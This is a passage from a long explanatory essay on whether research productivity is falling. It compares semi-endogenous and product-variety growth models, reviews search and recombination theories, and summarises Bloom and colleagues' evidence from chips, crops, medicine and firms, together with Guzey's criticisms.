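A β well above 0 would undermine the product-variety models much more than a slight error in κ. If β were 2 within a product line, for example, research productivity would fall to a quarter of its previous level each time the product's productivity doubled. Economists mostly tried to choose between the two theories using national data until later studies tested for such a decline more directly in individual products and firms.

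### Tests that point in different directions

If growth is semi-endogenous, steady productivity growth requires research effort to grow at a steady rate. In the product-variety models, it requires only that the share of resources going into research stay constant. The predictions therefore differ when research effort keeps rising but at a falling rate, as it did after 1950.

Ha and Howitt (2007) compared these predictions with US data for the second half of the twentieth century. The research workforce in five leading economies grew by an average of 4.7 percent a year, but its growth rate fell by more than two thirds between the early 1950s and 2000. US productivity growth averaged 1.4 percent a year with no significant trend, and US research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP in every year from 1957. This combination is roughly what the product-variety models require, whereas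 the semi-endogenous model implies that productivity growth should eventually have fallen.

Ha and Howitt also looked for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series that drift over time. They found none between productivity and research effort, which counts against the semi-endogenous model. All seven of their measures of research relative to the size of the economy appeared stable, as the product-variety models predict. They acknowledge that failing to find a relationship does not prove there is none, especially if research affects productivity only after long delays.

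They then fitted both models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used them to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was 8.51, almost twice the product-variety model's 4.35. The semi-endogenous model predicted a slowdown, but productivity growth had trended upward since 1975.

These results are weaker than they first appear. When Ha and Howitt fitted the models to the whole period, the semi-endogenous model had a slightly smaller error than the other model (4.35 versus 4.49), though it also had an extra adjustable parameter. A straight line, which uses no research data, did almost as well, with an error of 4.67. Many theories can fit growth that is nearly constant.

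The results also depend on whether space and defence research is included. It accounted for over half of US research spending in some years and grew especially fast in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Ha and Howitt excluded it, the growth rate of the research workforce no longer had a significant downward trend, and research spending rose significantly as a share of GDP. They concede that both changes favour the semi-endogenous model, but the cointegration tests and forecasts still favoured the product-variety models. Ha and Howitt prefer to include military research because it helped create the modern computer and aircraft industries. That is reasonable, although a dollar of defence research may not raise measured productivity as much as a dollar of civilian research.

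Jakob Madsen's 2008 tests, which used about a century of data from rich countries, also favoured the product-variety models. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reports that Madsen found strong evidence that research effort moves with the number of products or the size of the economy, but relatively weak evidence that productivity moves with research effort. ("Schumpeterian", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is another name for the product-variety models in this debate.)

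Herzer reviewed 17 studies that compared the theories. Nine favoured the product-variety models and only one favoured the semi-endogenous model. Three supported a hybrid in which ideas get harder to find and the number of products grows less than proportionally with population. Another three had results largely inconsistent with all of these theories, and one found evidence against the semi-endogenous model but did not clearly support the alternative. Estimates of λ ranged from below 0.1 to above 1.

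Herzer nevertheless doubts the majority conclusion, and some of the reasons are persuasive. Many studies measured knowledge by counting patents. The US patent stock grew 2.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2014, which in a standard growth model would imply that output per worker grew 4.3 percent a year, but it grew only 1.6 percent. Several studies also interpolated across long gaps in records of research employment or spending, which can hide a real relationship between research and productivity.

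The way a statistical test is set up can also determine its result. The US research share tripled between 1950 and 1993, which does not look like a stable series. Herzer found that a standard test still classifies the share as stable if it includes one lag, meaning that it allows for changes in the previous year, but not if it includes four. A study could therefore support the product-variety models only because it used too few lags.

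Even a stable research share would not settle the matter, because in the semi-endogenous model research effort can grow at the same rate as the workforce, which keeps the share constant. A temporary rise in the share speeds up growth for a while in both theories, so a correlation between the share and growth cannot distinguish them. To reject semi-endogenous growth, a study has to show that productivity does not move with research effort in the long run, and poor data can obscure that relationship.

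Herzer tested the theories with non-interpolated data on research employment in the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, and found strong support for semi-endogenous growth. Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, reached a compatible result with US data for 1953–2018. The evidence counted against models in which a constant research share sustains growth and supported several alternatives, including the semi-endogenous model. It was also consistent with researchers using up the easier discoveries, as in Jones's fishing pond analogy.

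Newer data include years when US productivity growth slowed, which makes the forecasts that failed in 2000 look less mistaken. An earlier version of *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, with data up to 2014, predicted that the slowdown would continue and that growth in output per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year. But a slowdown can have other causes, and a few decades of data provide little information about trends this slow. Recent tests have shifted the evidence toward semi-endogenous growth, but national data alone are probably not enough to answer the question.

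### Growth with a shrinking population

If long-run growth depends on a growing number of researchers, falling birth rates are a problem. The research workforce could still expand for some time without a larger population. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* suggests that underdevelopment in China and India, along with barriers to women inventors, has kept many talented people out of research, and that artificial intelligence could eventually augment or replace human researchers. Unless machines can replace them, however, the number of researchers cannot exceed the population.

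Jones's 2022 paper *The End of Economic Growth?* considers a population that shrinks indefinitely, as it would if families continued to have fewer than two children on average. The number of researchers eventually falls too, so technology approaches a ceiling and living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

Suppose technology is growing by 2 percent a year when the research workforce starts to shrink by 1 percent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 2, technology levels off at about 2.2 times its initial level. This ceiling exists because the workforce keeps shrinking, though diminishing returns make it lower. If β is 0, as in Romer's model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the number of researchers, and technology still levels off, at about 7.4 times its initial level.

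The product-variety models could avoid this outcome only if the number of products fell along with the population. If the old products remained, fewer and fewer researchers would work on improving each one, and growth would fade in these models too.

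## 1997–2009: Explanations of why successive discoveries cost more

The semi-endogenous model assumes that research productivity falls as technology advances, but it doesn't explain why. The cause matters for projecting this decline. Machines that do research will run short of good ideas as people do if such ideas are scarce, but they might avoid the problem if it arises only because people need longer and longer to learn what others already know. Economists have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute.

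### Searching for a better technique

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, sought to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant while US research employment rose. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and a new technique is useful only if it improves on the best one found so far.

Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the n-th draw sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records after n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

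| Draws so far | Expected records | Chance that the next draw is a record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

With any continuous distribution, every tenfold increase in the number of draws beyond the first few adds about 2.3 records. A steady flow of records therefore requires both the total number of draws and research effort to grow exponentially.

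The size of each improvement does depend on the distribution. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the theory, Kortum (1994) shows that a steady flow of records produces steady growth only if the distribution is Pareto. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−k), where a higher k means that very good ideas are rarer. If k is 2, one idea in 4 has a quality above 2, one in 16 above 4, and one in 64 above 8. Whatever the current best, a quarter of the ideas that beat it are at least twice as good, so the average percentage improvement stays constant. With a thinner-tailed distribution, such as the normal, records bring ever smaller percentage gains, and growth fades even if research effort rises exponentially.

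The Pareto case leads directly to the idea production function. After K draws the best technique has a quality of roughly K^(1/k), so doubling technology takes 2^k times as many draws in total. In terms of A and S, this becomes

growth of A = (1/k) · S · A^(−k)

Here λ is 1, β is k, and the return to research is 1/k.

Machines would face the same difficulty, since they would draw from the same distribution, only faster. Kortum also assumes that k is above 1, because otherwise the average idea would have infinite quality. The return to research is then below 1, and growth would slow even if every doubling of technology doubled the number of draws. Econometric estimates of 1/k were generally below 0.1. This would put k above 10, so doubling technology would require at least a thousand times as many draws. But at such values the model attributes only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth to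 industrial research, so these estimates are a poor guide to the economy as a whole.

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the distribution never changing. Kortum left out knowledge spillovers for simplicity and suggested that a later model could let discoveries shift the distribution upward. A better microscope, for instance, might improve everything that biologists try afterward. Such shifts would lower β, possibly by a lot.

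### Combining old ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) starts from the observation that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, much as new plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each combination that works can then be combined with other ideas. Matt Clancy's essay on such models, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, gives an example in which 100 ideas are combined in pairs and 1 percent of the pairs work. The table extends this example, with results rounded down.

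| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If each test costs $1 million, round 5 costs $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of US output in 2020. Round 6 costs $153 trillion, about seven times US output. From then on there are more promising pairs than anyone can afford to test, so the pace depends on the testing budget. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit to growth is the capacity to process potential ideas, not the supply of them.

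Once testing is the constraint, a fixed number of testers adds a fixed number of ideas per year. If technology rises in proportion to the number of ideas, β is 1. A testing budget that grows along with technology then gives steady exponential growth, at the threshold between slowing and accelerating. Machines could make growth accelerate by making tests cheaper or by picking pairs that are more likely to work. But Clancy points out that the share of pairs that work may not stay at 1 percent. If combinations of already complicated ideas fail more often, growth could slow or even stop.

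In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones merges recombination with Kortum's search. Researchers evaluate ingredients, and any subset of the ingredients is a recipe. N ingredients make 2^N recipes, which is about a thousand for 10 ingredients, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. The productivity of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses the best one. If the draws come from an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the best recipe's productivity rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. But that logarithm is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles productivity. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, productivity does too.

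Steady growth therefore requires a distribution with a tail of the right thickness, though not necessarily a Pareto distribution. The table below compares the two kinds of search.

| Distribution of ideas | Number of draws grows exponentially | Number of ingredients grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | growth fades | growth fades |
| Normal or exponential | growth fades | steady growth |
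| Lognormal | growth fades | accelerating growth |
| Pareto (thick tail) | steady growth | explosive growth |

In this model, a thinner tail raises β, while ingredients that make later ones easier to evaluate lower it. If the draws are normal and a given research effort always adds the same number of ingredients, β is 2. If researchers instead work 1.74 times as fast each time the number of ingredients doubles, β is 0.4. With λ = 1, the return to research is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, although good recipes are equally rare in both. So the scarcity of good ideas does not by itself determine whether growth can accelerate.

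The weakest assumption is probably that researchers can discard bad recipes at no cost. Charles Jones compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move among an enormous number of possibilities. Clancy explains that progress would slow if every recipe took some money or time to check, because the number of recipes grows faster than exponentially and the resources for checking them do not.

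Artificial intelligence might be better than people at searching through possible combinations of ideas. Clancy describes a 2018 model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which progress slows because researchers gradually lose the ability to search through these combinations. All three doubt that AI can remove this limit permanently. Just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office recognises over 150,000 subclasses of technology. No search could cover every combination, but a partial search can still be very useful, and the limit could be a long way off.

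Patent counts can test the two search models against each other. Under a Pareto distribution, records are large enough that a constant flow of them sustains growth, whereas under a thin-tailed one they are small, so their number has to keep rising. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the Pareto version. But by 2019 the annual figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Charles Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise would imply an eightfold increase in the growth rate, which did not happen.

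Changes in patent law could explain some of this, since a patent may now represent a smaller advance. So Charles Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, and even excluding computers and electronics, it grew 2.0 percent a year from 1950 to 2002. The number changed little between 1950 and 1980 and then rose eightfold in two decades, while growth in income per person was fairly stable. The evidence favours the combinatorial model but is not sufficient to estimate the shape of the tail.

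*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models competing firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger gains. AI performs a share of the research tasks and makes distant combinations relatively easier. But it also helps competitors, so a successful firm loses its monopoly sooner and has less reason to take on a difficult project.

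In the baseline simulation, firms attempt increasingly distant combinations as AI takes over research tasks, until it does about 80 percent of them, and less distant ones after that. Knowledge growth still keeps rising, because innovations arrive more often. In an alternative simulation, distant discoveries open up more opportunities for rivals, and research firms get in each other's way less. Distance then peaks at 25 percent automation and knowledge growth at about 70 percent, so automating more than about 70 percent of tasks slows knowledge growth.

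Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration, so this slowdown is a possibility rather than a forecast. It comes from weaker incentives to attempt radical work, not from ideas getting harder to find. In this model, a given number of research firms could sustain a constant growth rate forever, which amounts to β = 0. Public funding or longer patents might counteract the slowdown.

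### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn a field before they can add to it, and there is more to learn as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones argues that innovators respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, which makes each person less able to innovate alone and more reliant on teams. Consistent with this, inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time in his data, and inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were more specialised and worked in larger teams.

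If researchers finish training at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, their careers shrink from 40 years to 35, so they lose an eighth of their research time. Larger teams could matter more. If a problem that one generalist could once handle now takes three specialists, the same number of people can work on only a third as many problems.

Machines could avoid much of this burden. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* points out that an AI system could read all the relevant publications. A copy of a trained system also does not have to repeat the training. A β estimated from human researchers would then be too high for machines, but the correction might still not be large enough for growth to accelerate. If β is 3 for people and half of that comes from the burden of knowledge, β for machines would be 1.5. With λ = 1, the return to research would rise from one third to two thirds, still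 below 1. The return would exceed 1 only if the burden accounted for more than two thirds of β.

The size of the burden is also unclear. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that new theories often replace old ones instead of adding to them. Medieval astronomers could spend a lifetime mastering epicycles, the extra loops that made an Earth-centred model fit the observations. Once Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, astronomers could improve the model without most of that knowledge. Specialisation need not slow research either, since a programmer can use a laptop without learning how to make its chips. Tabarrok thinks decaying academic institutions could explain older researchers and larger teams as well as the burden does.

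The objection is strongest for whole theories that turn out to be wrong, which may be uncommon. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's. Even when a theory is replaced, the discoverer has to know the old one, as Copernicus did to show that his astronomy was better, so replacement reduces what later researchers must learn more than what the discoverer must. As for institutions, academic habits cannot easily explain why teams have also grown on patents.

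*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for the same signs in AI research. It covers 5,186 papers from twelve long-standing journals and conferences between 1983 and 2023, and 1,422 widely cited preprints since 2012. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose, and rose faster among the preprints. A reader replied that researchers now face pressure to publish more papers, and that collaborating is one way to do so. The essay's author accepted that cultural explanations were possible and called the results weak evidence of a rising burden. That seems about right, because the study did not measure researchers' ages or specialisation, and longer reference lists and larger teams do not show that a given advance took more work.

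### Duplicated research

The explanations so far concern β, whereas duplication lowers λ. Researchers who read the same literature tend to see the same promising next steps, and they often can't tell what others are trying until the results come out. (Expanding a field quickly may also draw in less talented people, which has a similar effect on the data.)

Suppose a field has 100 promising leads and each researcher picks one at random.

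| Researchers | Leads that at least one person pursues | Gain from doubling the researchers | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 90% | 0.93 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 37% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 13% | 0.18 |

In this example, λ falls as the number of researchers grows relative to the number of leads, and it would fall faster if most researchers preferred the same few leads. Crowding could therefore be worse in a sudden surge of machine researchers than it was in the past. But machines that shared their plans and failed experiments could divide up the leads and waste less effort than people do.

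Published estimates of λ vary widely, as Herzer's review showed. They average about 0.2, which would mean that doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15 percent. Estimates tend to be higher when researchers measure effort by the number of research workers, and lower when the sample includes only rich countries. Some of the low estimates are probably due to errors in measuring research effort, which make its effect look smaller than it is.

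The estimates are hard to check because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, all three pairs in the table below fit equally well. Their predictions differ only if research effort departs from its trend, for example by suddenly doubling and then resuming 4 percent growth.

| λ | β | Growth just after the doubling | Technology after 20 years, compared with no doubling | In the long run |
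|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0% | 12% higher | 19% higher |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | 7% higher | 19% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1% | 3% higher | 19% higher |

A large, abrupt change in research effort could therefore distinguish the effects of the two exponents, but such changes are rare at the national level. Even when national research effort rises quickly, results may take years to appear, and other influences on productivity can easily hide a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

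The value of λ also affects how fast growth would accelerate, so knowing the return to research is not enough to predict the speed. In the earlier example with a return to research of 5, λ was 1 and each doubling of technology raised the growth rate by 74 percent. With the same return and λ = 0.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by only 12 percent.

### When a field crowds around one success

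The example is optimistic in assuming that researchers choose leads at random, because they often follow a recent success. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the important keywords in each year's abstracts were distributed. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Over the next eight years, the coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33.

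AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period. AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year, and 53.81 percent of researchers' moves between fields across the whole dataset were into AI. That percentage alone is weak evidence of how strongly AI attracted researchers, since up to 46 percent of moves could have been out of AI.

Lu and colleagues also counted the distinct ideas in use, defining an idea as a noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. The number rose after each breakthrough and later dropped below the ceiling that a standard growth curve implied. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and severe after the Transformer. The count has begun to bend downward again since large language models arrived, but Lu and colleagues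 consider the period since 2022 too short for a firm conclusion.

They argue that growth theory wrongly treats difficulty as a property of the ideas alone. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas that the current approach has neglected, abandoning the alternatives makes it harder to find. Crowding would then lower λ for a while and also leave later researchers with less to work with, an effect that neither exponent in the idea production function captures properly.

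There is fairly strong evidence that researchers' attention narrowed, but not that this makes discoveries more expensive. The study uses keywords and nouns to measure what researchers write about, and has no measure of progress per researcher. AI systems became much more capable during the years when attention narrowed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a method that works can be efficient, and the drawback they predict would appear only when the method stops improving.

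AI research tools could strengthen the tendency if many scientists rely on the same few systems. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. They also cite a counterexample, in which basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

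## 2017–2020: Measuring research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and firms

Theories of search, recombination and the burden of knowledge explain why research productivity might fall. But until 2017, most evidence that it does fall came from national totals, which product-variety models could explain differently. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues circulated as a draft in 2017 and published in 2020, also looks at individual products, diseases and firms. Research productivity fell in almost every case, usually by several percent a year.

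The hypothesis being tested comes from Romer's model, in which a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. If the hypothesis is right, research productivity should have no trend, and doing ten times as much research in an industry should make its technology grow ten times as fast.

### Why measure one product at a time

Economists can't use national totals to test the claim in product-variety models that research per product has stayed constant. They can test it by comparing the number of researchers who work on corn with the growth of corn yields, because the number of other products doesn't affect that comparison. A large rise in corn research without faster yield growth would contradict the models.

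Case studies do not rule out the possibility that research on every product has diminishing returns but new products keep replacing old ones, as electric power replaced steam. National data help test this because, if all growth came from new products, total research effort would be the right input to measure, and research productivity for the whole economy should be constant.

This evidence leaves open the possibility that research productivity is falling for every existing product while a constant number of researchers invent new products at a constant rate. All the growth in research would then have gone into improving existing products. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely because no growth model explains why the number of people inventing new products would stay fixed while the population grew.

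The study divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers because most of its records show spending rather than the number of researchers. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 researchers for 35 years while real wages double, and its technology grows at a constant rate. Real research spending doubles, so dividing the growth rate by spending would wrongly suggest that research productivity had halved. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 researchers at the start and the end, and so no decline in productivity. The study counts spending on equipment and materials as the number of researchers it could have hired.

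The wage series is the average income of US men with at least four years of college. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. The series would then understate how much pay rose for researchers of equal ability, and the study would overstate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations using GDP per person instead of the wage and got similar results.

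### The US economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, the measure of output is average TFP growth in each decade. The measure of research is investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of the fall reflects the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and 1990s, when TFP growth recovered, but by the 2000s it had fallen by a factor of 1.7 from its 1980s level. At the average rate of decline since the 1930s, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

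### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant since 1971. They measure research effort from the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the number of transistors per chip kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or an average of 6.8 percent a year. This estimate depends on which research counts as work on chips.

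| Research included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Each firm's research in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold |
| All research by specialist chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 26-fold |
| Intel only, in proportion to its semiconductor patents | 347-fold |
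| Intel and AMD only, in proportion to their semiconductor patents | 352-fold |

The figures for Intel and AMD are a poor guide to the chip industry as a whole. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its 347-fold increase mainly reflects its growth from a tiny firm into a giant. The 8-fold estimate is better than the baseline in one respect, because firms increasingly did research outside semiconductors. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010.

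### Crop yields

Bloom and colleagues measured technology in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the average US harvest per acre. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. They smoothed the data to remove most of the effect of weather, then compared growth over five-year periods with public and private research spending. One spending series covers only research on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. A broader one adds research on protecting crops, including herbicides and pesticides.

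| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, seeds only | Change in research productivity, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Change in research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
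| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold fall | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall |

Cotton is an exception on the broader measure, with research productivity rising 1.3 percent a year. The figures imply that cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, although research effort had less than doubled. Corn yields, by contrast, were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start, despite far more research.

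Farmers can also raise yields without any new knowledge, by using more fertiliser or moving production to better land, so the estimates for single crops are rather rough. The broader series is probably the better comparison, since pesticides also raise the harvest. It shows smaller falls for corn, soybeans and wheat, as well as the rise for cotton.

### New drugs, cancer and heart disease

The number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while pharmaceutical firms' research effort rose 9-fold over roughly the same period. Research productivity, measured as approvals per unit of effort, fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its initial level by 2014. This measure weights minor and major drugs equally, though only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes.

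Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life medical progress saves. They multiplied a disease's share of all deaths by the average years of life its victims lose and by the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of deaths, its victims lose 12 years on average, and its death rate falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people.

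Research spending by disease is hard to find, so the study counts scientific publications as the research input. One version includes every publication on the disease in PubMed, a database of medical research, and another includes only reports of clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Rise in publications | Fall in research productivity | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in research productivity per trial |
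|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Cancer research became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. In 1985, each published trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder, which a constant β cannot represent.

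Publications are a weak measure of effort. If scientists start dividing the same work into more papers, the count rises without any additional research, and research productivity appears to fall. The large differences between the two halves of the table suggest that the choice of measure matters a great deal. Medical knowledge also takes years to reach patients, so comparing deaths and publications in the same year may match the benefits to the wrong research.

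### Listed firms

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, so the study also covers publicly traded US firms that report research spending. It compares each firm's research effort with its growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade since 1980.

| Firms observed for | Number of firms | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity, measured by sales |
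|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades | 1,712 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Three decades | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Four decades | 149 | 14-fold | 40-fold |

Across all the measures, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year, or 2.5-fold per decade. It rose for some firms, including 22 percent of those in the two-decade sample. Hardly any firms had the roughly constant research productivity that the hypothesis predicts.

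In their main results, Bloom and colleagues exclude decades in which a firm shrank, reasoning that innovation cannot explain negative growth. This could bias the result, but when they included those decades and set any growth rate below 1 percent to 1 percent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold over three decades.

A more serious problem is that sales are only loosely related to technology. A firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, and many firms go public while they are growing unusually fast. Their growth would probably slow as they matured even if ideas were not getting harder to find. The firm data make it more likely that the case studies are representative, but the rates of decline are less reliable than those for chips.

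### Calculating β from growth rates

With λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β). It therefore falls β times as fast as technology grows, so

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of A

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent, so β is 7/35 = 0.2. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent, so β is above 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for the economy at 3.4 in their 2017 draft and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. Their estimate for chips is 0.2 in both.

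Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, but chip technology also advanced much further. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling lowered research productivity by only 13 percent, for a total fall of 18-fold. TFP doubled only about one and a half times between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet research productivity fell 41-fold. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases with a positive β, and their research productivity fell quickly because the industry kept expanding its research effort. Bloom and colleagues attribute this expansion to demand, since better chips are useful in so many industries that firms were willing to pay for progress even as it became more expensive.

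In the 2017 draft, β for crops ranges from 2.5 to 7.2, except in the second cotton series, where it is −0.9. For listed firms it ranges from 0.9 to 1.8. There are no estimates for medicine, because output there is measured in years of life saved and numbers of drugs, which are not growth rates.

The return to research is 1/β when λ is 1, so it is about 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips. With a return of 0.32, growth would accelerate only if each doubling of technology increased research effort more than 8.6-fold. A machine workforce that only doubled each time would fall far short. The return of 5 for chips is less encouraging than it looks, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip researchers.

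### Duplication and spillovers

These figures assume that doubling research effort doubles progress (λ = 1). If λ is 0.75, research productivity falls about 9-fold instead of 18-fold for chips, and about 19-fold instead of 41-fold for the economy. If λ is 0.2, about the average of the published estimates, the falls are only 1.8-fold and 3.3-fold. Most of the apparent decline could therefore come from duplicated work. But a lower λ would not make the return to research any higher, so the choice of λ affects the apparent size of the decline much more than it affects whether growth could accelerate.

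Research outside an industry can also improve its products. A discovery in materials science might lead to a better chip without appearing in the chip industry's research spending. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers would make the industry's research look more productive, so leaving them out can't by itself create a false decline in research productivity.

Leaving out research done outside the industry could exaggerate a decline in research productivity if that research mattered more at the start. Suppose that half of all research relevant to chips took place outside the industry in 1971, and that this outside research never grew. The industry's own effort rose 18-fold, from 1 unit to 18, but total effort would have risen only 9.5-fold, from 2 units to 19. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for such a pattern in chips. Missing data on early firms would have a similar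 effect, so they included companies such as Fairchild that are no longer prominent.

The national calculation has a similar problem, because US firms use ideas from abroad but the measure of research effort covers only investment in the United States. Foreign research has also grown a great deal, so including it would probably still leave a large decline in research productivity, but it would change the estimate of β.

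### Guzey's criticisms

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to both the case studies and the use of TFP. They first argue that the result for chips depends on how an idea is defined. In the same data, research productivity fell 18-fold if a chip idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if it adds a fixed number. Productivity rises under the second definition because the yearly increase in transistors was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971.

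Bloom and colleagues also use different units for different cases. They measure progress in chips and crops as percentage growth, but progress in life expectancy in years, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a constant number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to fit the historical trend guarantees a constant output of ideas, so measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers grows.

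Critics are right that the results don't show that ideas in the everyday sense have become scarcer, but they go too far in claiming that the result was guaranteed. The study uses actual growth in crops, firms and the whole economy, and growth in cotton yields rose enough to raise research productivity on one measure. If transistor growth had sped up 18-fold along with research, research productivity in chips would not have declined. Measuring life expectancy gains in years also makes the decline look slightly smaller than percentages would, because a steady gain of 1.8 years per decade is 2.6 percent of a 70-year life but only 2.3 percent of an 80-year one.

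Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and they chose exponential growth because it underlies the rise in living standards. Percentages are also the right unit for deciding whether growth can accelerate, because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate.

Guzey and colleagues also try to make the decline for chips disappear, in four steps:

| Assumption | Rise in relevant research effort |
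|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Count only semiconductor research, as in one of Bloom and colleagues' own estimates | 8-fold |
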